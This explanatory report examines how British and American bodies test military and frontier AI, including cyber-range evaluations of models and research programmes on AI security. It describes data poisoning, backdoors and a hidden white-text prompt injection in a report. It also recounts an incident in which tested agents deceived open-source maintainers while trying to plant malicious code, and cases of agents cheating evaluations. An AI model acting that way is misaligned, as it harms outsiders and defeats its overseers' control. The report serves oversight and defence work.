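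The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. That is still nearly four programmes for each civilian post, compared with about two before the cuts. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as being cancelled or finishing their tests. The order also interrupted a support contract, and staff had trouble getting test data for about two months.

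Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. GAO agreed that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO identified a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

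The cuts affect AI directly, because the office lost its directorate for emerging technologies. The office had also helped to fund research by Lanus and colleagues on testing language models, which they presented 20 days before Hegseth's order. The public can also see less of the office's work. Members of Congress complained in a letter published in August that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

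Even at full strength, DOT&E would probably not have checked a language model that a unit bought to summarise reports, since its list consists of weapon programmes. The unit's own part of the department is responsible for such a model, with guidance from CDAO. In October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* described how CDAO's Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

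GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, while three didn't know whether there would be any. These ten cases can't represent the 378 that the department had counted by February 2026.

### Who sets, runs and validates the tests

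The closest British comparison with Scale's benchmarks is the AI Model Arena, although its September 2026 competition tested computer vision instead of language.

| | Pentagon language-model benchmarks | British AI Model Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | CDAO and Scale, with military staff helping to write and judge the answers | The Defence AI Centre and the military customer, with Advai |
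| Who runs it | Scale built the benchmarks into its own testing platform | Software on a platform that the ministry developed with Advai |
| Who validates the result | No public record of an outside check | The ministry plans fuller tests before deployment, and the risk owner judges the evidence |

Both governments rely on a private company to help design the test and to supply the means of running it. In both, a central office writes the guidance, and each armed service or agency has to apply it and has its own lead or officer for responsible AI. Both governments are short of qualified people.

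The two countries differ mainly in who has to check the result. In the United States, DOT&E checks the testing of major weapons, and it answers to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. JSP 936 requires no comparable outside check, so a British risk owner can accept the evidence for an AI-guided weapon on the ministry's own authority. Much the same is true of the Pentagon's language models when they aren't part of a major weapon, because the organisation that wants to use a model also decides whether its tests were good enough.

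## How cyber agencies commission research on AI security

Cyber agencies often can't say precisely in advance what they want research on AI security to find out, because researchers are still discovering the attacks. A ministry that pays for a test of a vehicle detector can be more specific, for example by asking how many vehicles the detector misses in haze. In *Principles for the security of machine learning*, the NCSC warns developers that the principles "do not provide a checklist", and that many proposed defences may be imperfect or untested outside research.

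Without a complete checklist of attacks, a contractor who reports that no attack succeeded has shown only that the ones they tried failed. Research can uncover an attack that nobody had thought of, or show that a popular defence doesn't work. Even a disappointing project can be worth the money, because if a promising tool for finding hidden faults misses most of them, the NCSC learns not to recommend it. But nobody can set a pass mark for a discovery or promise one by a given date.

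*Securing the age of AI* is Powell's interview for BCS, the British computing institute, with the NCSC's technical director for security of AI research, identified only as Kate. She said that test environments differ from real operations and that it is unrealistic to test an AI system for every vulnerability. She therefore wants engineers to design systems that limit the damage from a failure. The government is also funding research to understand new weaknesses before attackers exploit them. In October the NCSC (2026) added a chapter on AI to its book of research problems.

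### What attackers target

The NCSC has sorted known attacks into classes. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* lists seven classes from a 2026 paper by the agency. The examples below apply these classes to the vehicle detector.

| Class of attack | Example |
|---|---|
| Model characterisation | An enemy sends the detector thousands of pictures to work out how it responds |
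| Model inversion | An enemy uses the detector's answers to reconstruct secret training images |
| Training data poisoning | Somebody plants doctored pictures in the data that the supplier trains on |
| Malicious model training | A dishonest engineer trains the detector to ignore one type of lorry |
| Model input manipulation | A crew covers a van with a pattern that fools the detector |
| Model artifact manipulation | An intruder alters the stored model file after training |
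| Model hardware attacks | An intruder interferes with the chip that runs the detector |

Ordinary cyber security helps against some attacks on AI, for example by keeping intruders away from the model file. Others need defences made for machine learning, and the NCSC considers many of those immature or not yet widely used. It particularly wants more research on malicious training and hardware attacks.

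An attacker might need to control only a few dozen training samples to poison a model, according to Alina Oprea, a Northeastern University professor who co-wrote a guide to attacks that the US standards agency NIST published in January 2024. If an attacker doctors 50 pictures out of a million, an inspector who looks at 1,000 at random has about a 5% chance of seeing any of the 50, and would have to look at about 58,000 to raise that chance to 95%. The inspector would also have to recognise the doctored picture, which might show an ordinary van with a small mark on its roof. AISI lists a study of this danger in language models, *Feasibility of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks during Pre-Training & Fine-Tuning*, as work in progress.

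A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning training data, or by training a complete model with a backdoor and giving it away. The detector's supplier might download that model in good faith because it performs well, then adapt it to detect military vehicles. The backdoor may survive the adaptation, and inspecting the supplier's own pictures would not reveal it, because it came from data the supplier never had.

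Methods for finding backdoors are still in development. In February 2026 Microsoft published research on the properties of backdoors in open-weight language models and described it as groundwork for a practical scanner. A ministry could ask a contractor to scan a model today, but if the scan found no backdoor, the ministry would have trouble judging how reliable that result was.

Language models are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which they follow instructions hidden in the material they read. For example, somebody could add a line of white text to the after-action report about the late bridge, with an instruction to write that the radios worked perfectly. An officer would not see the line against the white page, but the model would read it and might follow it. Kate told Grant Powell that this weakness is difficult to eliminate because language models do not fundamentally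 distinguish data from instructions.

Engineers can reduce the damage by filtering what the model reads and limiting what it can do. If the model can only write summaries, the attack produces a false summary, but if it can also send email, the attack might leak the brigade's files. The result of a test therefore depends on the model's permissions as well as the model itself.

There is a reasonable case for spending the money elsewhere. According to Kate, most recent incidents described as attacks on the AI supply chain were traditional software attacks, and better security practices could have prevented many of them. A department with unpatched old servers would probably gain more from fixing them than from a study of backdoors. But engineers already know how to patch a server, while nobody yet has a dependable way to find a backdoor. Waiting until attackers use backdoors widely would leave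 little time to develop a detection method.

### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

Britain's main partnership for this work is the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which the government launched at a NATO cyber defence conference in November 2024. LASR (2024) announced that its initial funding would come from the Integrated Security Fund, which pays for national security work across government. University of Oxford's *Oxford University to Lead AI Security Research Through New National Laboratory Partnership* gives the sum as £8.22 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget for one year. The government called the funding "catalytic", meaning it hoped industry would add its own money.

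The public partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, the Foreign Office, DSIT and Dstl. Sims, writing in *Security Matters* magazine, also lists AISI. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* lists them as a single partner, "HM Government", which works with companies to turn research into tools with both civilian and military uses. So an outsider can't tell how much each body pays or which of them chooses the research questions. The choice matters because Dstl might want to protect a drone on a battlefield, while the NCSC might care more about an assistant that reads civil servants' email.

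Three research institutions do much of the academic work. Oxford planned to begin with ten doctoral students in five departments, from computer science to physics. Its Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre studies supply chains and how well countries have prepared for attacks on AI. The Alan Turing Institute does research to support LASR's national security aims and brings in other universities. At Queen's University Belfast, the Centre for Secure Information Technologies works with companies to develop and demonstrate security products that use AI. Earlier in 2024, the government had published the university's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*.

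Funding doctoral students is a slow way to answer an urgent question, but it helps ease the shortage of skilled people that government officials keep describing. A student who spends three or four years attacking models could later work for the NCSC or a testing company, or judge other people's tests for the ministry.

Plexal, an innovation company based in east London, runs the work with start-ups. In 2025 it invited small companies to work on the security of AI agents for ten weeks, from late August to the end of October. It offered funding, mentoring and access to tools, but didn't state how much money each company would get. Cisco's *Building Trustworthy AI* (2025) also lists a secure testbed, where companies could try out their products, and desks at LASR's London hub. One problem set for the companies was how an agent can find other agents and check their identity before working with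 them. Without such a check, an attacker could pose as a trusted travel-booking agent, for example, and collect passport details from other agents.

Cisco, the American networking and security company, became LASR's first technology partner in May 2025. It supports LASR's calls to start-ups and advises on strategy and investment. LASR also describes a collaboration between Cisco, GCHQ and the NCSC on research and demonstration projects in the North West of England. None of these announcements gives the value of Cisco's contribution. Cisco can offer experience of defending real networks, which a university may lack. It also has a commercial interest in AI security, so the government needs to make sure LASR studies problems that matter to the country, including those Cisco has no product for.

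### What the supply-chain companies had to do

At the end of 2025 LASR issued a second call, this time for small British companies that could secure the AI supply chain. Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* sets out three tasks:

- deploy AI securely "at the edge" of critical infrastructure, and monitor it there
- establish where the components of an AI system came from and whether they are trustworthy
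- protect the integrity of a model throughout its life

"At the edge" means on or near the equipment that uses the model, instead of in a distant data centre. A camera at an electricity substation might run its own model to spot intruders. Engineers may visit it only a few times a year, so they need another way to notice if somebody tampers with the model or if its accuracy drifts.

Plexal chose three companies. Mind Foundry, which grew out of the University of Oxford, makes AI that interprets sensor data for defence and security customers. Secure Agentics watches AI agents for signs that an attacker has compromised them or that they are acting in unintended ways, and can intervene. Tikos Technologies traces which parts of a model become active as it produces an answer.

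The Tikos approach could help find the detector's backdoor. An accuracy test would probably miss the roof mark, but a tool that examines the model's internal activity might detect an unusual pattern unrelated to finding vehicles. To test this, researchers could put backdoors into half of a set of models, hide which ones, and count how many the tool identified. They would also have to count false alarms. If one in every 100 models had a backdoor, and the tool caught 90% of the bad models but wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, about 11 of every 12 alarms would be false.

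Plexal announced the companies and their tasks but did not report results of this kind. The programme is meant to produce practical solutions in the near term, so buyers may soon have products to choose from, but a company's selection is not evidence that its product works. LASR backed these companies to develop their technology, much as DASA did with Advai.

### What has come out of LASR, and whether its funding has grown

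GCSCC's *AI Cybersecurity*, a page by Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, describes a draft National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric that closely matches a task LASR gave to the university. The centre is developing the metric with the UK government, and a country would use it to assess its ability to secure AI and decide what to improve first. LASR probably paid for the work, although the page doesn't mention LASR. The metric would help a government plan its spending, but an army couldn't use it to find out whether a particular detector has a backdoor.

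It is early to judge the rest of the academic programme by its results. Any students who started in autumn 2025 are unlikely to finish their doctorates before autumn 2028, although they would normally publish papers before then.

LASR has become more active since its launch, with Cisco's arrival and the calls to small companies, but it is unclear whether its funding has grown. Neither LASR nor the government appears to have published a total since the original £8.22 million, which could have covered the new activity. Without a figure for industry's contribution, the public also can't tell whether the "catalytic" model has worked. If companies had added £8 million in cash, they would have roughly doubled the money available, but advice and publicity from Cisco would be much harder to value.

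### Cyber Resilience Test Facilities

For finished products, the NCSC instead approves private laboratories, called Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, and writes the principles they apply. A company that wants independent evidence about its product approaches one of these laboratories. This lets the NCSC extend testing to many more products than its own staff could examine, but the NCSC doesn't choose the products.

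The agency announced the scheme in May 2025. In July, NCC Group (2025), a British security company, said it was one of three accredited laboratories at launch. Infinum later reported in *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities* that its subsidiary AMR CyberSecurity had joined them. The consultancy CGI also offers the tests, and stresses in *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved Cyber Resilience Test Facility* (2025) that the scheme covers many kinds of connected technology, not only security tools.

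The laboratories apply principles-based assurance, the NCSC's claims-and-evidence method. The NCSC's *Product Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT) Assurance Principles and Claims* (2025) sets out 18 principles. Fourteen match the government's voluntary code for software companies and cover areas such as secure design and prompt updates. The other four concern the product itself, including who can log in and whether it records security events. An assessor might read documents, interview staff or audit the results of the company's own tests.

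The company receives a report of the results and the faults it needs to fix. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches New Cybersecurity Assessment Initiatives to Drive Secure by Design* (2025), a product that meets the standard also earns an NCSC logo, which the company can use in its marketing. The report is more useful to a careful buyer, because a logo can't show what the company has demonstrated, what depends on how the buyer deploys the product, or where risk remains. NCC Group says the scheme should help organisations understand all three.

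### Whether the facilities cover AI

The scheme accepts any product, including an AI product, that connects to a public network such as the internet. The April 2025 principles contain no claims specific to AI, and the NCSC states that the tests do not assess how well a product does its job. The vehicle detector could satisfy all 18 principles and still contain a backdoor or miss half the vehicles in haze.

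Some of the existing claims nearly address the problem. One requires the company to identify every third-party component, verify its integrity and test it before use. An assessor could reasonably treat a downloaded model as such a component. Verifying its integrity would show that nobody had altered the file since its publisher released it, but wouldn't reveal a backdoor the publisher had put there. Another claim is that the software validates the data it receives, for example by checking that a date of birth is a real date. The white text in the after-action report would pass a similar check because it is a normal English sentence.

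To assure AI products properly, the NCSC would have to add claims about the origin of training data, resistance to manipulated inputs and limits on what an agent can do. It would also have to decide what evidence is good enough to support them. An assessor can test a login system by inspecting the design and trying a few forbidden actions, but testing a detector would require building attacks against that particular model. This takes longer and requires different skills, so the laboratories would need to hire or train people who could do it. The scheme would also need a rule about retraining, since an update to the model could invalidate the result.

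DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* proposed a voluntary code with baseline security requirements for all AI, which the department planned to take to an international standards body. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard published in 2026, now defines baseline requirements for AI models and systems. The NCSC helped shape the standard and could turn its requirements into claims for the laboratories to check. The agency planned to review the principles every autumn and publish changes the following February, so it wouldn't need to create a separate scheme.

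The current baseline tests are designed for a "commodity" threat, roughly an attacker who uses widely available tools against the product's software. Companies that face stronger attackers have to ask the NCSC or a laboratory to assess the hardware too. An army's detector would need this assessment, because an enemy might capture a drone and take its processor apart.

### How other countries draw on outside researchers

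Other governments have used outside expertise to catalogue attacks on AI. NIST wrote its 2024 guide with Oprea and with researchers from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. NIST acknowledged that the available defences were "incomplete at best". In France, a working group of Hub France IA, an AI association, and Campus Cyber, a centre for the cyber security industry, produced the 137-page *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (Hub France IA, 2026).

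Catalogues of attacks on AI systems can need revising quickly. The second edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026) was published 13 months after the first. A buyer who had copied the first edition into a three-year testing contract could have paid for two years of tests based on an old list. The contract could instead require the tester to use the latest edition, with an agreed price for the extra work.

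These catalogues involve looser collaboration than LASR. A company's researchers can help write one without a government contract, and the finished catalogue is available to everyone. LASR funds particular students and start-ups with public money, and the government may keep some of their findings secret. LASR also planned to work with other countries, starting with NATO allies and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. These countries could save money by dividing up the research, since a backdoor in a popular model endangers all of them.

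### Using AI to test government systems

Governments can also use AI to find flaws in their own software. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of hackathons in 2026, in which teams from nine public organisations used frontier models to scan published government code. One team passed each repository, or collection of code, through six stages of AI agents that challenged one another's conclusions, and a person then checked the results. The teams recorded 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each before staff costs. Chapman (2026), in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences*, reports that Project Dromos, the name for two pilots that probably included the hackathons, had produced 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments by December. The government said that it had fixed all the critical ones, and set aside another £24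 million to expand the work. These results identify weaknesses in the departments' software but do not establish how reliable the AI is. A high count could come from a good model or from bad code, and nobody knows how many flaws the models missed. To measure a model's reliability, testers would have to plant known flaws in a copy of the code, then count how many the model found and how many false alarms it raised.

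## How governments test frontier models for security risks

A government that tests a frontier model without planning to buy it depends on the developer for access, preferably before public release. AISI has worked this way since it began in 2023. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, an early description of AISI's plans, reported partnerships with 22 organisations. AISI later said that it concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best available. It argued that state testers are uniquely able to use national security information in their work.

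AISI can report what it finds when it tests a frontier model and try to persuade the developer to change something, but the developer decides whether to release the model. A risk owner in the Ministry of Defence, by contrast, can refuse a vehicle detector that fails its tests.

### One evaluation from access to publication

AISI's test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the process works. OpenAI voluntarily gave AISI a version of the model before its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing ran from 10 to 13 November 2026, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. These safeguards are the training and filters that normally make the model refuse or limit help with hacking. AISI wanted to measure what the model could do, and refusals would have hidden that.

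The model had to break into Zero Energy, a cyber range that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. The testers gave it a goal and left it to work without human help in each of 12 runs. Half of the runs took about 15 hours or more, and the shortest took over five. Together they must have lasted more than 120 hours, which is longer than the four days of testing, so AISI must have run several at once.

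On 17 November OpenAI published the model's system card, a document that describes its tests and safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber security, the top tier of its risk framework. AISI said its results supported the rating, because the model had devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk requests and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. It is unclear how much AISI's findings influenced those measures.

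AISI published its own results on 1 December, two weeks after the system card. What it told ministers, and when, is not public.

### The firms behind the tests

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build Zero Energy, and that the NCSC helped review its security design. AISI does not appear to have published SpecterOps's fee or the terms of its work. The earlier order from SpecOpsInc, a supplier with a similar name, cannot have covered Zero Energy, because it ended a year before AISI began building its harder ranges.

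AISI has also bought cyber tests and tasks from other firms, including Trail of Bits and Hack the Box, according to its contract notices. In joint research with the private evaluator Irregular, AISI found that testers must let recent models process very large amounts of text to see the full extent of their cyber skills. A tester who stops a model early to save money may therefore conclude that it can't do a task it would have completed if left to run longer.

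Irregular also tests models for their developers. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation carried out with OpenAI. In one set of 226 challenges, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 86, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Few people have the skills to write such challenges, so AISI and the companies whose models it tests will sometimes draw on the same experts.

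### How Zero Energy works

AISI used to build a vulnerable route into each of its simulated networks and test whether a model could find and follow it. One of these networks, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that the first version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

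AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted attack route. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate parts, for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for their most sensitive tasks, computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and software on the machines looks for signs of an attack. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account, and has to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part.

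AISI tested three OpenAI models, with these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault interrupted a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, but the medians in the table are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months that people had spent building the range. The comparison is misleading because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs. AISI has not published a time for skilled human attackers on Zero Energy.

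As well as applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about how the network's services behaved, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The difference between 78% and 100% matters much less here than it would for a vehicle detector, because an attacker needs only one success and can try again. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a 78% success rate would raise the average cost of a success from $168 to about $215. On a real network, however, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

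A larger uncertainty comes from testing only one network. AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times against the same simulated company, so the results are good evidence about that company but much weaker evidence about others. To estimate how often the model would succeed against hardened networks in general, AISI would need to build many of them, each with different software and security mistakes.

### What the simulated network left out

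No security team watched Zero Energy. In a well-defended company, staff might notice strange activity, disconnect a computer and reset its passwords during the attack. AISI's test therefore can't show whether the models would avoid detection, keep their access or do serious damage on a live network.

Other features made the task easier. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. The computers also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although AISI had meant them to break into the outer computers first, as a real attacker would have to.

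The models had no internet access, which made the task harder because they couldn't look up documents or download tools as a human attacker would. AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could also improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which may be the more urgent question while most attacks still involve people.

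The network's small size made it harder to attack in some ways and easier in others. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A real company's network gives an attacker more ways in, because staff can fall for a fake email and old servers may have unfixed flaws. But a larger network also takes longer to explore.

AISI plans a new version of the range with two starting points, one outside the network and one inside it. This would show whether the models can get in without relying on the router. Testing the models against human or AI defenders is also important, but it would make the results harder to compare, since a skilled team might stop an attack that an inexperienced one missed.

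### After a model passes the hardest test

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to be much longer before any model passed the Zero Energy range. Both Astra models passed it at the first opportunity, and AISI had no harder range to test them on.

When a model completes a range every time, its success rate on that range can't rise any further. AISI can still compare time and cost, both of which fell by more than 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It can also use sets of separate challenges that vary widely in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra failed 140 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's set, which left plenty of room to measure improvement in a better model. AISI also needs harder ranges, because separate challenges don't show whether a model can link many steps into one attack.

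Frequent model releases make it difficult to keep tests hard enough. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, but AISI published results on GPT-6 Astra from another evaluation in late September and was testing its successor by 10 November. If AISI waits until a model passes one range before starting the next, it could go for months without a test that the best models fail. It would do better to develop several ranges at once, although some might become too easy before they were used.

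The result also removes an argument for releasing a model. In 2024 AISI published a template for showing that an AI system lacks offensive cyber skills. A developer could present a model's failures on hard tests as evidence that it was too weak to be dangerous. Once the model passes those tests, the developer has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from misusing its skills. Testers then need to attack the safeguards, which Zero Energy did not examine. Safeguards alone may not be enough. In February 2026 AISI announced that it had found an automated way to break through the strongest defences then in use.

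A government must also warn the people who could be attacked. The NCSC argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk for every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency advised IT teams to reduce what they expose to the internet and to install security updates within hours. The NCSC published its warning on the same day as AISI's results, so the two bodies had evidently prepared their announcements together.

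The national advice to update quickly and expose fewer systems would be worth following even if AISI had overestimated the models, because both measures also protect against ordinary hackers. The simulation covered a single company with no defenders, which is arguably weak evidence for national advice. A more drastic measure, such as blocking a release, would need stronger evidence, including tests against active defenders and with safeguards switched on.

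Organisations may not have long to prepare. If open-weight models still trail by the four to seven months that AISI measured earlier, one would match GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills between about March and June 2027, and its users could remove any safeguards. AISI cautioned that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps, so it could take longer.

### The agents that acted against real people

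Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI, which disclosed this in August, had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in ten of those runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had come close to succeeding and that stopping them had depended on people's vigilance.

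Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models stayed within the limits in all 44 of their runs. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used material that earlier ones had left online. Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves, and AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

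The agents did not break out of AISI's test environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters. Some of the instructions also contained a mistake that made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the limits in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since it hadn't been clear that this was necessary.

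In April AISI had reported that an agent in a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it and who one of its human operators was. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI had announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Both findings suggested that capable agents would go beyond what their testers intended, although neither predicted an attack on a real project. AISI admits that it did not reconsider the risk of internet access quickly enough.

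Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute announced that it could resume most of its evaluation work after making three changes with support from the NCSC:

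- **Internet access:** AISI tightened its controls, and staff now have to justify giving an agent access.
- **Live monitoring:** software watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its limits.
- **Test design:** staff assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and check that it can solve the task in the intended way.

The November runs on Zero Energy had no internet access. This protected outsiders, but it made the test less realistic and may have led AISI to underestimate the model. Testers can restore some realism by copying public tools and documents into the closed network.

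The router mistake in Zero Energy shows that AISI's design checks can still miss errors. Because the network was closed, the mistake only made the test easier, but a similar one on a range with open internet access might have exposed somebody else's computers. Containment therefore has to work even when the testers have misunderstood their own range.

AISI also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to conduct an independent review, although the two organisations had not settled its scope when the incident report came out. In AISI's own follow-up simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

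### Who answers for harm

AISI took responsibility for the immediate clean-up. It notified GitHub, which hosted the project, helped remove what the agents had left there, and contacted other affected people. It did not say who would have paid if the attack had succeeded. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the government did not make AISI's staff available to comment.

Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code, and a company that used it had lost £2 million. The company could accuse AISI of carelessness for choosing to give the agents internet access without watching them live. AISI might reply that it could not have foreseen the attack because the agents' behaviour was more severe than it had expected, but this defence would be much weaker after a second incident.

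The company might also blame Anthropic, which built the model and let AISI switch off the filters. Anthropic could answer that AISI designed the test and controlled the machines. A contractor could also face a claim if it had written the faulty instructions. Criminal law would be hard to apply, because computer misuse offences depend largely on what a person intended or knew, and nobody told the agent to attack the project.

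The problem is harder when a contractor runs the model. The British government could afford to pay £2 million, but a start-up with ten employees might go bankrupt and leave the victim with nothing. In the July tests, all the runs took place on AISI's own research systems, so AISI could stop them immediately and had the records to investigate. This is a good reason to let contractors build ranges but keep the most dangerous runs in a government facility. A department that does let a contractor run a test should require the same containment and agree in advance who will compensate outsiders.

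On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Reports would help victims find out what happened, but they wouldn't settle who should pay. It is also unclear whether the duty would cover an outside tester that runs somebody else's model.

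### Early access in the United States

In June 2026 a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House had finalised a framework for testing models' hacking skills by 4 August.

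Developers have reason to doubt how voluntary early government access to their models is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice. A developer may be legally free to refuse early access, but it knows that the government can take its product off the market for weeks.

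CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious body to carry out such tests, and it has worked with AISI before. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share access, and later that year they examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it had weaker cyber skills than the leading American closed models. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) refers to an American partner as the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which may be a new name for CAISI.

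The administration has refused to release information on the framework, The Information reported in November, so outsiders can't tell how much of the testing CAISI does itself and how much contractors do. This matters because a private firm that tests unreleased models would learn a great deal about competing developers' products.

### The dispute over who tests first

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. In September 2026, it became clear that AISI also depended on the White House.

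*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cyber policy, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI and limited it to a group of American organisations.

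On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to test the models, and that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

The American request had a reasonable purpose. If a new model can find serious flaws in government networks, each extra organisation that holds it before those flaws are fixed adds some risk of a leak. But Britain also needs to protect its own networks, and it loses time whenever the United States goes first. If American testers used all 30 days of early access, AISI could not start until the day of release.

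The dispute was short. On 11 October the *Telegraph* newspaper reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. A month later, AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra a week before OpenAI published the model's system card. AISI's published results for Zero Energy still cover only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other developers' models in future.

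A British law could give AISI a right of access by requiring companies to submit models for testing before selling them in Britain. But it couldn't override an American export control, and a company might respond by delaying its British launch. AISI says it doesn't want to impose requirements on developers, and hopes to help them agree on good practice that could later become formal standards.

For now, AISI influences developers mainly by being useful to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, which gives developers a reason to keep cooperating. It can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. AISI could buy access to a closed model already on sale, like any other customer, but the safeguards would be on and attackers would have had access for just as long.

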